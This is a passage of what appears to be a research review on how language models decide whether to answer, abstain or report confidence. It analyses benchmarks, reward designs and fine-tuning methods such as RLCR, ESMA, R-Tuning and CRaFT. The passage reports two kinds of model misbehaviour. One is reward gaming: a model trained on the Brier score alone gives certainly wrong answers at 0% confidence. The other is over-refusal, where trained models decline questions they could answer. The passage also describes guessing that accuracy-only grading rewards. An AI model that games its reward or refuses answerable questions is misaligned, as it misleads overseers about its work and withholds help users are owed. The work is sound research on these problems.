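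Cacioli calls a model blanket-confident if it keeps at least 95% of its answers and blanket-withdrawing if it keeps at most 10%. A model counts as selective if it withdraws wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones. The 20 models divide as follows:

| Pattern | Models |
|---|---|
| Keeps nearly everything | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think |
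| Withdraws nearly everything | DeepSeek R1 |
| Selective | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen Coder 480B, Qwen 80B Instruct, GPT-5.4, Qwen 235B Instruct, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 3 12B |
| No consistent pattern | The other six, including GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 nano |

The cut-offs are conventions, and moving them by 5 points would reclassify nine or ten of the models. GLM-5 misses the selective group by less than half a point.

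A bigger problem is that strong models make few mistakes on these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 93 points on the quantity task, but it got only two of the 88 questions wrong (97.7% accuracy). Without that task, its average difference would fall from 39 points to about 26, assuming the average weights the five tasks equally. Gemini 3 Flash made about 14 mistakes in 362 questions on the four tasks that the battery scores by accuracy. Keeping everything is reasonable for a model that is right 96% of the time, unless mistakes are very harmful, and the prompt gives no information about how harmful they are.

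The errors on six questions in the word-learning task are more worrying. These questions were designed to mislead, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept all six answers and bet on them. This resembles the deceptive questions in the Haifa experiment, because the models seem to have had no sign of error that they could have acted on.

In the sixth task, the model chooses before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly on 98.6% of the questions, although both were selective about which answers to keep on the other tasks. Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers afterwards but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand.

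The payoffs may be a simpler explanation. Even if a hint guaranteed a right answer, a model should ask for one only when its chance of answering correctly without it is below 50%. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 on this task, so answering directly was usually the best choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for hints on 13.9% of the questions and scored 0.80. The task can't establish that Sonnet ignores its doubts, because a capable model has little reason to act on them here.

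### Why guessing pays

If models answer too often when mistakes are costly, the likeliest place to look for the cause is in how developers train and compare them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, and a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else:

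- Guess: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = **0.2 points**
- Say "I don't know": **0 points**

If mistakes carried a one-point penalty, abstaining would score higher than a guess with a 20% chance of being right, which would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, which is the payoff rule with λ = 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

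An analysis of ten popular benchmarks found that nine, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming benchmark SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair response that contains a made-up fact.

A model can produce plausible wrong answers because of the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. It can't infer a person's birthday from patterns in the text, as it can with spelling. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but this would lower its score if the developer measures success by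 accuracy.

In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Abstaining reduced the number of right answers as well as wrong ones. A company that compared a model with and without abstention by accuracy alone would therefore choose the version that made more mistakes.

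These results show what the scores reward. They are less direct evidence of what causes models to guess, because a benchmark affects a model only through the choices of the model's developers. Kalai and colleagues do not compare a model trained under right-or-wrong grading with one trained with a penalty.

Their remedy is to write the scoring rule into each question, which they call an open rubric. For a threshold of 75%, for example, the question would state that a mistake loses 3 points. Developers could then see whether a model guesses when there is no penalty for mistakes and abstains when there is one. RiskEval's prompt is an open rubric, and the models it tested mostly ignored the penalty. Stating the rule in a benchmark may therefore change behaviour only if developers start training models to score well under that rule.

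### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward right answers directly. Suppose a model abstains on half its attempts at a question and guesses on the other half, and 20% of its guesses are right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guesses average 0.2, abstentions average 0, and all attempts together average 0.1. Training makes outputs that score above the average more likely, so the model will guess more often. This happens even if very few guesses are right, as long as some are.

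Developers use rewards of this kind to train reasoning models, especially on maths and code, where a program can check the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models abstain less. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out necessary information. In one question, a user asks how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

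Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets, and often invented information that was missing from the question. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

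Both models learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written, rather than directly from a reward for right answers, so they may have copied the habit of always reaching an answer. Tülu 3 provides better evidence about rewards because its developers published versions from each stage of training. Its abstention generally improved as it learned from example responses and human preferences, although it got worse on questions with missing context. Abstention then fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

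The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. This looks like a monitoring-control gap, but doubt in the written reasoning is a noisy signal. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted it as abstention, they also counted more abstentions on questions that did have an answer. The problem was worst in models such as s1, which its developers had encouraged to stop and question itself.

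A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. RiskEval's instruction to use confidence had almost no effect. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can detect from the question alone that the dog's weight is missing, but to abstain on a hard but answerable question, it has to estimate its own chance of being right.

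In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the more controlled experiment, measuring the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained four small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions.

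After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of maths problems fell from 30% to 8%, and 11 of the 12 resulting rates were below 10%. The training problems all had answers, so the models were never rewarded for answering an unanswerable one, but they learned to answer solvable problems and did the same with unanswerable ones.

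Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. After training on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the same unanswerable maths problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell moderately on GSM8K, from 90% to 85%, and did not change on another maths benchmark. The smallest model barely improved on the maths sets until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

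Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The reward does not require that. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and p the chance that the model would get it right if it does have an answer. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p, so the model should refuse only when

$$u > (1-u)p.$$

If the model can tell that a question has an answer, u is zero and refusing never earns more than guessing, even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. The reward therefore teaches the model to spot defective questions but still favours guessing on questions that are answerable but too hard for it.

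The 99% refusal rate on factual questions is also hard to interpret, because the accuracy benchmarks contained maths and science problems but no ordinary factual questions. A model that had learned to refuse nearly anything that wasn't a calculation could reach the same rate. Detecting this would require a set of answerable factual questions.

### Whether newer models still guess

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and at least one later reasoning model abstains much more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the first grading paper, compares two of the company's reasoning models on SimpleQA:

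| | Abstains | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate across all questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses λ points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ per hundred questions and the newer model scores 22 − 26λ, so the newer model is ahead when λ is above about 0.04. It was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Reasoning training does not always produce a model that answers everything, but this comparison does not identify which change in training made the difference.

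Instructions also affect the newer model's caution to some extent. Kalai and colleagues report that it became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions stated how answers would be scored. A stated rubric with no penalty for wrong answers tells the model to make its best guess, so a model that normally abstains can earn extra points by guessing. That change made the model answer more often, but RiskEval found that raising the penalty did little to make GPT-5 mini abstain more often.

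By spring 2026 the pattern varied by developer. In Cacioli's battery, Gemini 3.1 Pro still kept nearly all its answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. None of these experiments includes the flagship models released in the summer and autumn of 2026, so they don't show whether those models still answer when they should abstain.

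## Training the confidence report, and whether decisions follow

When a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, a developer can train the confidence report directly. The developer can check whether an answer is right, but not whether 70% was the right confidence to report for it. Training therefore needs a score that depends only on the reported confidence and whether the answer is right, and that is best on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one example.

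### Why the honest probability scores best

Suppose a model reports confidence q in an answer whose true chance of being right is p. Its Brier score is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

A lower score is better. The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a report of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

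The squaring matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance between report and outcome would train the same model to claim certainty. Its expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Like the payoff rule, the score rewards a model for using any information it has about its accuracy, but the score can't create that information.

A model can also cheat easily by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which earns a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they trained a model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

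Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports its confidence q as p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true chance that it is. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules work too, as long as the penalty is bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough to outweigh it.

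However, the reward also favours guessing. Declining counts as a wrong answer, so a model that declines and reports 0% confidence earns nothing, while a guess with an honestly reported chance p of being right earns p² on average, which is positive for any p above zero. The decision threshold is therefore zero, as it is under right-or-wrong grading, so RLCR teaches a model to answer even when it reports being only 10% sure.

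In a toy experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw, or declines by answering "−1" with zero confidence. The model trained with the Brier score kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of only 0.02. A second model, trained with a logarithmic score that sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, declined nearly every time.

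Damani and colleagues treat the second model's behaviour as a collapse, because they want models that attempt the task. But declining was the correct decision under that reward. With the logarithmic score, an honest guess has an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when p is more than about 65%. If all distributions over the five options are equally likely, even five identical draws give the next one only a 60% chance of matching. The model should therefore always decline. Both rewards favour honest reports, but they set very different thresholds for answering, and the two models behaved accordingly. (On real questions the logarithmic version did not collapse, and its accuracy was only slightly lower.)

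### What calibration rewards achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

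The researchers trained a comparison model with a reward for correctness alone. They tried three ways of estimating its confidence in its answers: asking the model, training a separate classifier to predict whether each answer was right, and averaging the probabilities of the words in the answer. They then tested all the models on a version of HotpotQA with both necessary paragraphs present, and on six other benchmarks.

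| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
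| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved the confidence reports with almost no loss of accuracy. After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, but its output probabilities did so with an AUROC of 0.72. The reports therefore left out useful information that was available, as with GPT-4o on SimpleQA, which helps explain how RLCR could improve them. The reports RLCR produced were nearly as good as the output probabilities at ranking answers and much better calibrated.

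The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the comparison model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Discrimination improved less in other models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.09, compared with 0.38 when trained with the correctness reward, but its AUROC was only 0.58. Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR also had an AUROC of 0.58. A program that withheld these models' low-confidence answers would still let many wrong ones through.

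Damani and colleagues use the confidence reports, but a program makes the decision. It samples several responses to a question and weights each answer's vote by its stated confidence. On average across seven benchmarks, this was more accurate than a simple majority vote or choosing the most confident response.

Damani and colleagues do not test whether the RLCR model withholds doubtful answers to real questions. One of their comparison models learned to abstain under a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. But they tested it with a prompt telling it never to abstain, because they wanted confidence figures for all its answers. Testing whether better confidence reports change decisions would require giving the RLCR model and the correctness-trained model the same option to abstain, then comparing which answers each withheld. *RL-ARC* (2026) still uses the RLCR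 reward, combining it with confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

### Reporting what the model would say again

Models can also be trained to report confidence that mainly tracks how consistent their answers are, rather than how accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models for "faithful calibration", in which stated confidence matches the model's "intrinsic" confidence. The paper estimates this intrinsic confidence by sampling several responses and checking how consistently the model makes the same claim. This consistency can be high even when the claim is wrong.

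The reward also includes smaller terms for accuracy and ordinary calibration. When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, these terms push its reported confidence down while the main term pushes it up.

The model attaches a confidence figure to each sentence it writes. It then makes a second judgement, predicting what share of those figures match its intrinsic confidence. If the true share is F and the prediction is F̂, the accuracy of this second judgement is

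$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

During training, the model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those with above-average rewards. When a response's figures are more faithful than average, the algorithm multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. For example, suppose three of a response's four figures match. Predicting that 75% match gives a multiplier of 2, while predicting 25% gives 1.75. Even a prediction that far off lowers the multiplier by only an eighth, so Z adds a mild preference for accurate predictions among responses whose figures are already more faithful than average.

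Liu and colleagues report that this feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The models trained on one dataset, but their faithfulness improved on ten tasks without a loss of accuracy. They also became better at predicting how faithful their reports were.

These results cover confidence reports, accuracy and wording. They do not test whether a model trained this way would withhold more of its doubtful answers, and the reward has no term for abstaining or asking for help. A separate language model chooses the hedges when it rewrites the trained model's response, replacing each confidence figure with a phrase that suits the reader. This makes the uncertainty easier for the reader to act on, but leaves the decision to them.

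### A report that carried over to abstention

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did measure the model's own decisions after training its reports. In their method, the Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), they ask a model a trivia question in one conversation and ask it in another whether it knows the answer. The second conversation does not include the first answer, so the model has to judge its knowledge from the question.

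A right answer earns one point, and so does a yes or no that matches whether the answer was right:

| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of being right is p, saying yes earns 2p on average and saying no always earns 1, so the model should say yes when p is above 50%. Giving a wrong answer on purpose and then admitting ignorance earns only 1, so the cheat that ruined training on the Brier score alone gives no advantage here.

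ESMA makes a set of copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on both kinds of question. It then shifts the original weights towards the changes that scored above average, and repeats. This method does not calculate how each weight affects the reward. Park and colleagues chose it because the reward depends on how a model behaves across two separate conversations.

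Their main measure, d′, compares how often a model says yes when its answer is right (the hit rate) with how often it says yes when its answer is wrong (the false alarm rate):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, which largely removes the effect of a general tendency to say yes. A d′ of zero means chance performance. For Qwen2.5 3B, the published figures imply that the hit rate rose from 23% to 71% and the false alarm rate from 15% to 31%, raising d′ from 0.29 to 1.02. Four other small models ended between 0.89 and 0.94. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 without this training, and Gemini 3 Flash, which said yes to 96% of questions, scored 0.68.

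To test whether the model had only learned to say yes to familiar names, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a set of invented facts before giving it ESMA training on ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had not been trained to judge its knowledge of them.

To test decisions, they gave the models a single prompt that asked the question and included an instruction to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. This prompt was not used in training. Their simplest score counts a match when a model answers a question it gets right or abstains on one it gets wrong. For Qwen2.5 3B, the score rose from 60% to 78%. This could be misleading, because if "I don't know" itself counts as a wrong answer, every abstention is a match and a model can raise its score by refusing more.

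A stricter score avoids the problem by using the model's correctness in the original conversation, where it had to answer. A question counts only if the yes-or-no report matches that correctness and the later decision matches both. The last column below divides this score by the share of questions with a correct report, which gives the share of correct reports that the decision followed.

| Model | Report matches correctness | Decision matches too | Correct reports followed |
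|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.3% | 31.5% | 59% |
| with ESMA | 68.9% | 45.9% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.7% | 28.9% | 46% |
| with ESMA | 69.6% | 59.7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.7% | 34.9% | 57% |
| with ESMA | 69.9% | 55.5% | 79% |

Abstaining at a fixed rate can't explain the 3B model's result. After training, that policy could have produced at most 36% in the middle column, and the model reached 59.7%. The margin is smaller for the 7B model (55.5% against a maximum of 49%) and tiny for the 1.5B model.

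The untrained 3B model also had a clear monitoring-control gap on some questions. It correctly said that it didn't know the answer to 54% of them, but it went on to answer at least 47% of that group when it could have abstained. After training it answered at most 30% of the corresponding group. (The untrained model said no to 82% of all questions, though, so its admissions of ignorance were not very informative.)

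Among these methods, this is the best evidence that training a model to report its confidence more accurately can also change its decisions. It doesn't prove that the report guides the decision, since both may depend on some other judgement that training improved, such as how obscure the question is. The extra caution also led to fewer correct answers. The trained 3B model got 51% of the questions right when it had to answer and 41% when it could abstain. The prompt gave no penalty for mistakes, so the test can't show whether the model would require more confidence before answering if the penalty were higher.

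### Training the decision and watching the report

If reports and decisions use the same internal confidence signal, training the decision should also improve the report. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests this prediction on Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this figure with how the model spreads probability across the answer options in a separate run. In the Delegate Game, the model answers a question or hands it to a teammate.

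The training labels for the Delegate Game are only "answer" or "delegate", but after fine-tuning on them, the model's stated confidence followed its answer uncertainty more closely. The two had already agreed at better than chance before this training, and ordinary instruction tuning had strengthened the connection. The paper therefore argues that the model already had a weak ability to assess itself, and that training teaches it to use this existing signal in both its reports and its decisions.

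The paper reports that, after training, linear probes could more easily recover the model's uncertainty about its answer from the activations that precede a confidence report. In those activations, the directions for high or low stated confidence also lined up with directions for certainty about an answer. Intervening on the relevant directions changed stated confidence but left accuracy largely the same, so the model's internal uncertainty signal appears to help cause the report.

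But the comparison is with the model's own uncertainty, as in faithful calibration, so closer agreement is useful only to the extent that this uncertainty predicts correctness. The interventions also provide more direct evidence about reports than about what drives delegation.

In the usual version of the Delegate Game, the model replies with either an answer or the option to delegate, so these compete for the same probability. A strong preference for one answer could therefore reduce delegation without any self-assessment. Ackerman tested for this with a version in which the model first chooses only whether to answer or delegate. Among models that had done well in the original game, decisions generally still followed the earlier uncertainty, but less closely. Competition between the options may explain part of the original effect, although Ackerman notes that the new version's awkward wording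 may have confused the models.

Training on one kind of self-assessment does not always improve another. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on one confidence task and tested on a different one showed almost no average change in discrimination, on either of two measures, across six benchmarks. The transfer from delegation to reports in Llama-3.1-8B therefore may not extend to other pairs of tasks, and it would be risky to assume that any training on uncertainty will improve both reports and decisions.

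### Working out the right choice and making another

A related failure occurs in tasks that don't require the model to judge its own knowledge. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on multi-armed bandits. In these games, a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons whose average payoffs differ and are unknown to the player. A player who always presses the best button found so far may never discover a better one.

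A standard strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), values each button at its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks each time the player presses the button, and an untried button has infinite value. The player presses the button with the highest value, and so tries every button at least once.

Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write out the UCB calculation at each step and then act on it, in 64 games of 50 steps. The model identified the button with the highest value in 87% of its calculations. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, a failure they call the knowing-doing gap. In 58% of cases it was greedy, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.

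They then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions on the payoffs the models earned. Both models lost less relative to perfect play. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points after an initial fall. It also became less likely to copy the most frequent choice in its recent history. When there were few repetitions, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a point for each new button tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

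Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27B model but trained only the smaller ones, and after training they reported payoffs and exploration but did not repeat the comparison between calculations and choices. The smaller models played better after training, but they might have done so without becoming more likely to act on their own calculations.

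This gap resembles the monitoring-control gap, because in both cases a model produces information that should settle its decision and then decides otherwise. In the bandit game, though, the model can calculate each button's UCB value from the history in its prompt, without having to estimate whether its own answer is right. Uncertainty is also a reason to try a button in a bandit game but a reason to withhold a factual answer, so a model that learned to explore more would not necessarily learn to abstain.

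Two methods other than reinforcement learning also helped. When Schmied and colleagues made the 27B model try every button once at the start of each game, it played almost as well as UCB. They also fine-tuned the 2B model on 32,000 games played by UCB. The 2B model matched UCB's performance whether the examples included the calculations or only the choices, so in this simple task a model could learn to make good decisions just by copying them.

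## Teaching abstention from labelled examples

Abstention is harder to teach by example than a bandit game, where the best move doesn't depend on which model is playing. Whether "I don't know" is the right reply depends on whether the particular model can answer the question correctly, so existing question-and-answer datasets don't contain the right labels. Researchers have to test the model first and label the questions based on the results.

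### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out a basic recipe that later papers still use as a baseline:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
2. Compare its answers with the answer key, and separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Write new target responses. In one version, a refusal replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong. In the main version, every target contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.
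4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

In the main version, every answer in the training data is correct, including those followed by "I am unsure". The model therefore learns to recognise the kind of question it used to fail, which is different from spotting a mistake in an answer it has just written. It still answers every time, so someone else has to withhold the answers it marks as unsure.

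Zhang and colleagues measured how well the trained models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but on subjects that appeared in training, five of the six gains were smaller than one point out of 100. The sixth was 17 points and came from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

### How one attempt mislabels knowledge

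Suppose a model samples its answers, so it can reply differently each time. The table shows five invented results. The last three columns give the label when the rule requires a right answer on a single attempt, on at least one of ten attempts, or on all ten.

| Question | First attempt | Right in ten | One attempt | At least 1 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Finland | Helsinki (right) | 10 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
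| Symbol for tungsten | Tu (wrong) | 7 | Don't know | Answer | Don't know |
| Birth month of a minor poet | March (right) | 1 | Answer | Answer | Don't know |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney (wrong) | 0 | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know |
| The poet's first school | A made-up name (wrong) | 0 | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know |

Labelling from a single attempt mislabels two of the five examples. The model usually gives the correct symbol for tungsten but got it wrong this time, so the label trains it to refuse. It also guessed the poet's birth month correctly by luck, and that label trains it to answer.

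These errors partly cancel out in a large training set. If a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 similar questions, labelling each question from a single attempt will mark about 700 of them "answer" and 300 "don't know". A model that learned this proportion, and then gave the more probable response, would answer them all. That is the right policy when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. The noise is more harmful if the model memorises individual labels.

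A variant of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure", so choosing the labels doesn't require an answer key. This would correct both mistakes in the example, but it would label the question about Australia's capital "sure", because the model answers Sydney every time.

### Early changes to the labels

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions and compared several ways of turning them into training data for Llama 2 models. Their "absolute" method counts a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The "confidence" method keeps this cut-off and adds a statement of confidence to the answers for known questions. The "multisample" method makes each of the ten answers a separate training example and replaces the wrong ones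 with "I don't know". The tungsten question would appear seven times with an answer and three times with a refusal.

Two metrics measure how the model changed. Prudence is the share of refusals among questions that the model did not answer correctly before or after training. Over-conservativeness is the share of refusals among questions that it answered correctly before training.

| Method (Llama 2 Chat 13B) | Prudence | Over-conservativeness |
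|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% |

The absolute method did better than the prompt on both measures, so training did more than raise the refusal rate. The multisample method caught the most errors but also made the model refuse more questions it had known how to answer.

Each cut-off implies a threshold for deciding whether to answer. Answering whenever the chance of being right is at least 10% makes sense only if the penalty for a mistake is no more than about a ninth of the reward for a right answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported results with a cut-off of 100%, which no finite penalty would justify. They found that the model refuses more often when more questions are labelled "I don't know".

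Cheng and colleagues also tried a different training objective, direct preference optimisation (DPO), after supervised fine-tuning made their model too cautious. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses, so it can mark a refusal as the worse response to a question the model can answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning only provides responses to copy. With DPO, the model refused fewer of the questions it could answer.

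More recent work has moved towards finer labels. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) collects 20 sampled answers to each question, plus the model's most probable answer, and trains a small added output layer to produce a confidence score instead of a refusal. This avoids fixing a threshold in the labels, but a further step is then needed to decide from the score whether to answer.

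### Labels that go stale

The labels describe the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the model. It may become able to answer a question that the training data still labels for refusal. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this dynamic conflict.

To measure it, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then retested it on all the questions. Among MMLU questions where the model had originally given the right option less than 50% probability, that probability rose on 69%, although training had supplied none of the answers.

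That figure overstates the problem because it counts any rise. A question that went from 20% to 21% is included, even though "don't know" is still the right label for it. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, only 12 to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved, depending on the number of training questions. The published counts also imply that on MMLU the probability rose on only about 13% of the questions that started at 50% or above. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model's probabilities less extreme without making it much better at the questions it used to fail.

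Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, runs this trial fine-tuning first and discards the low-scoring questions that improve. It then assigns the label "I don't know" to the remaining questions with the least certain answers. It therefore tends to leave out confident mistakes such as Sydney, so the model trains on few refusals of the questions where its confidence is most misleading.

### Over-refusal

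Stale labels may cause over-refusal, and so may the mix of labels. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, four out of five refusal-training examples were labelled "I don't know", although Llama 3 8B got only about a third of the TriviaQA test questions wrong.

Before training, the model answered 66.8% of these questions correctly and 33.2% incorrectly. After standard refusal training based on correctness, it answered 45.4% correctly and 13.2% incorrectly, and declined the other 41.4%. Withholding the same share of its original answers at random would have left 39.1% correct and 19.5% incorrect, so the refusals were somewhat selective.

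Whether the training is worthwhile depends on λ, the penalty for each wrong answer. Per hundred questions, the original model scores 66.8 − 33.2λ and the trained one scores 45.4 − 13.2λ. The trained model scores higher when λ is above about 1.1, but above 3.4 both models score worse than refusing every question.

Some of the lost answers probably come from damage to the model's ability to answer rather than from over-refusal. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ordinary answers, with no refusals in the data, its accuracy still fell to 55.0%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* uses LoRA to limit this kind of damage.

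Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a test that can separate the two. Whenever a model abstains, they ask it for its best guess anyway. They then subtract the share of right guesses that it had withheld from the share of wrong ones. Over-conservativeness compares a model with its former self, whereas this test measures what the current model would have said. (I-CALM itself is a prompting method.)

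CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but it made the models more cautious in most tests. On MMLU, the share of questions that Llama 3 8B declined rose from 14.5% under standard refusal training to 37.1%. Its wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6% and its right answers from 63.9% to 53.3%. Across two models and four benchmarks, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than standard refusal training in seven of eight cases. Giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones can be a good trade, as it is on MMLU when λ is above about 0.9, but these results don't show that the model refuses fewer questions it could have answered.

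### Learning which topics to refuse

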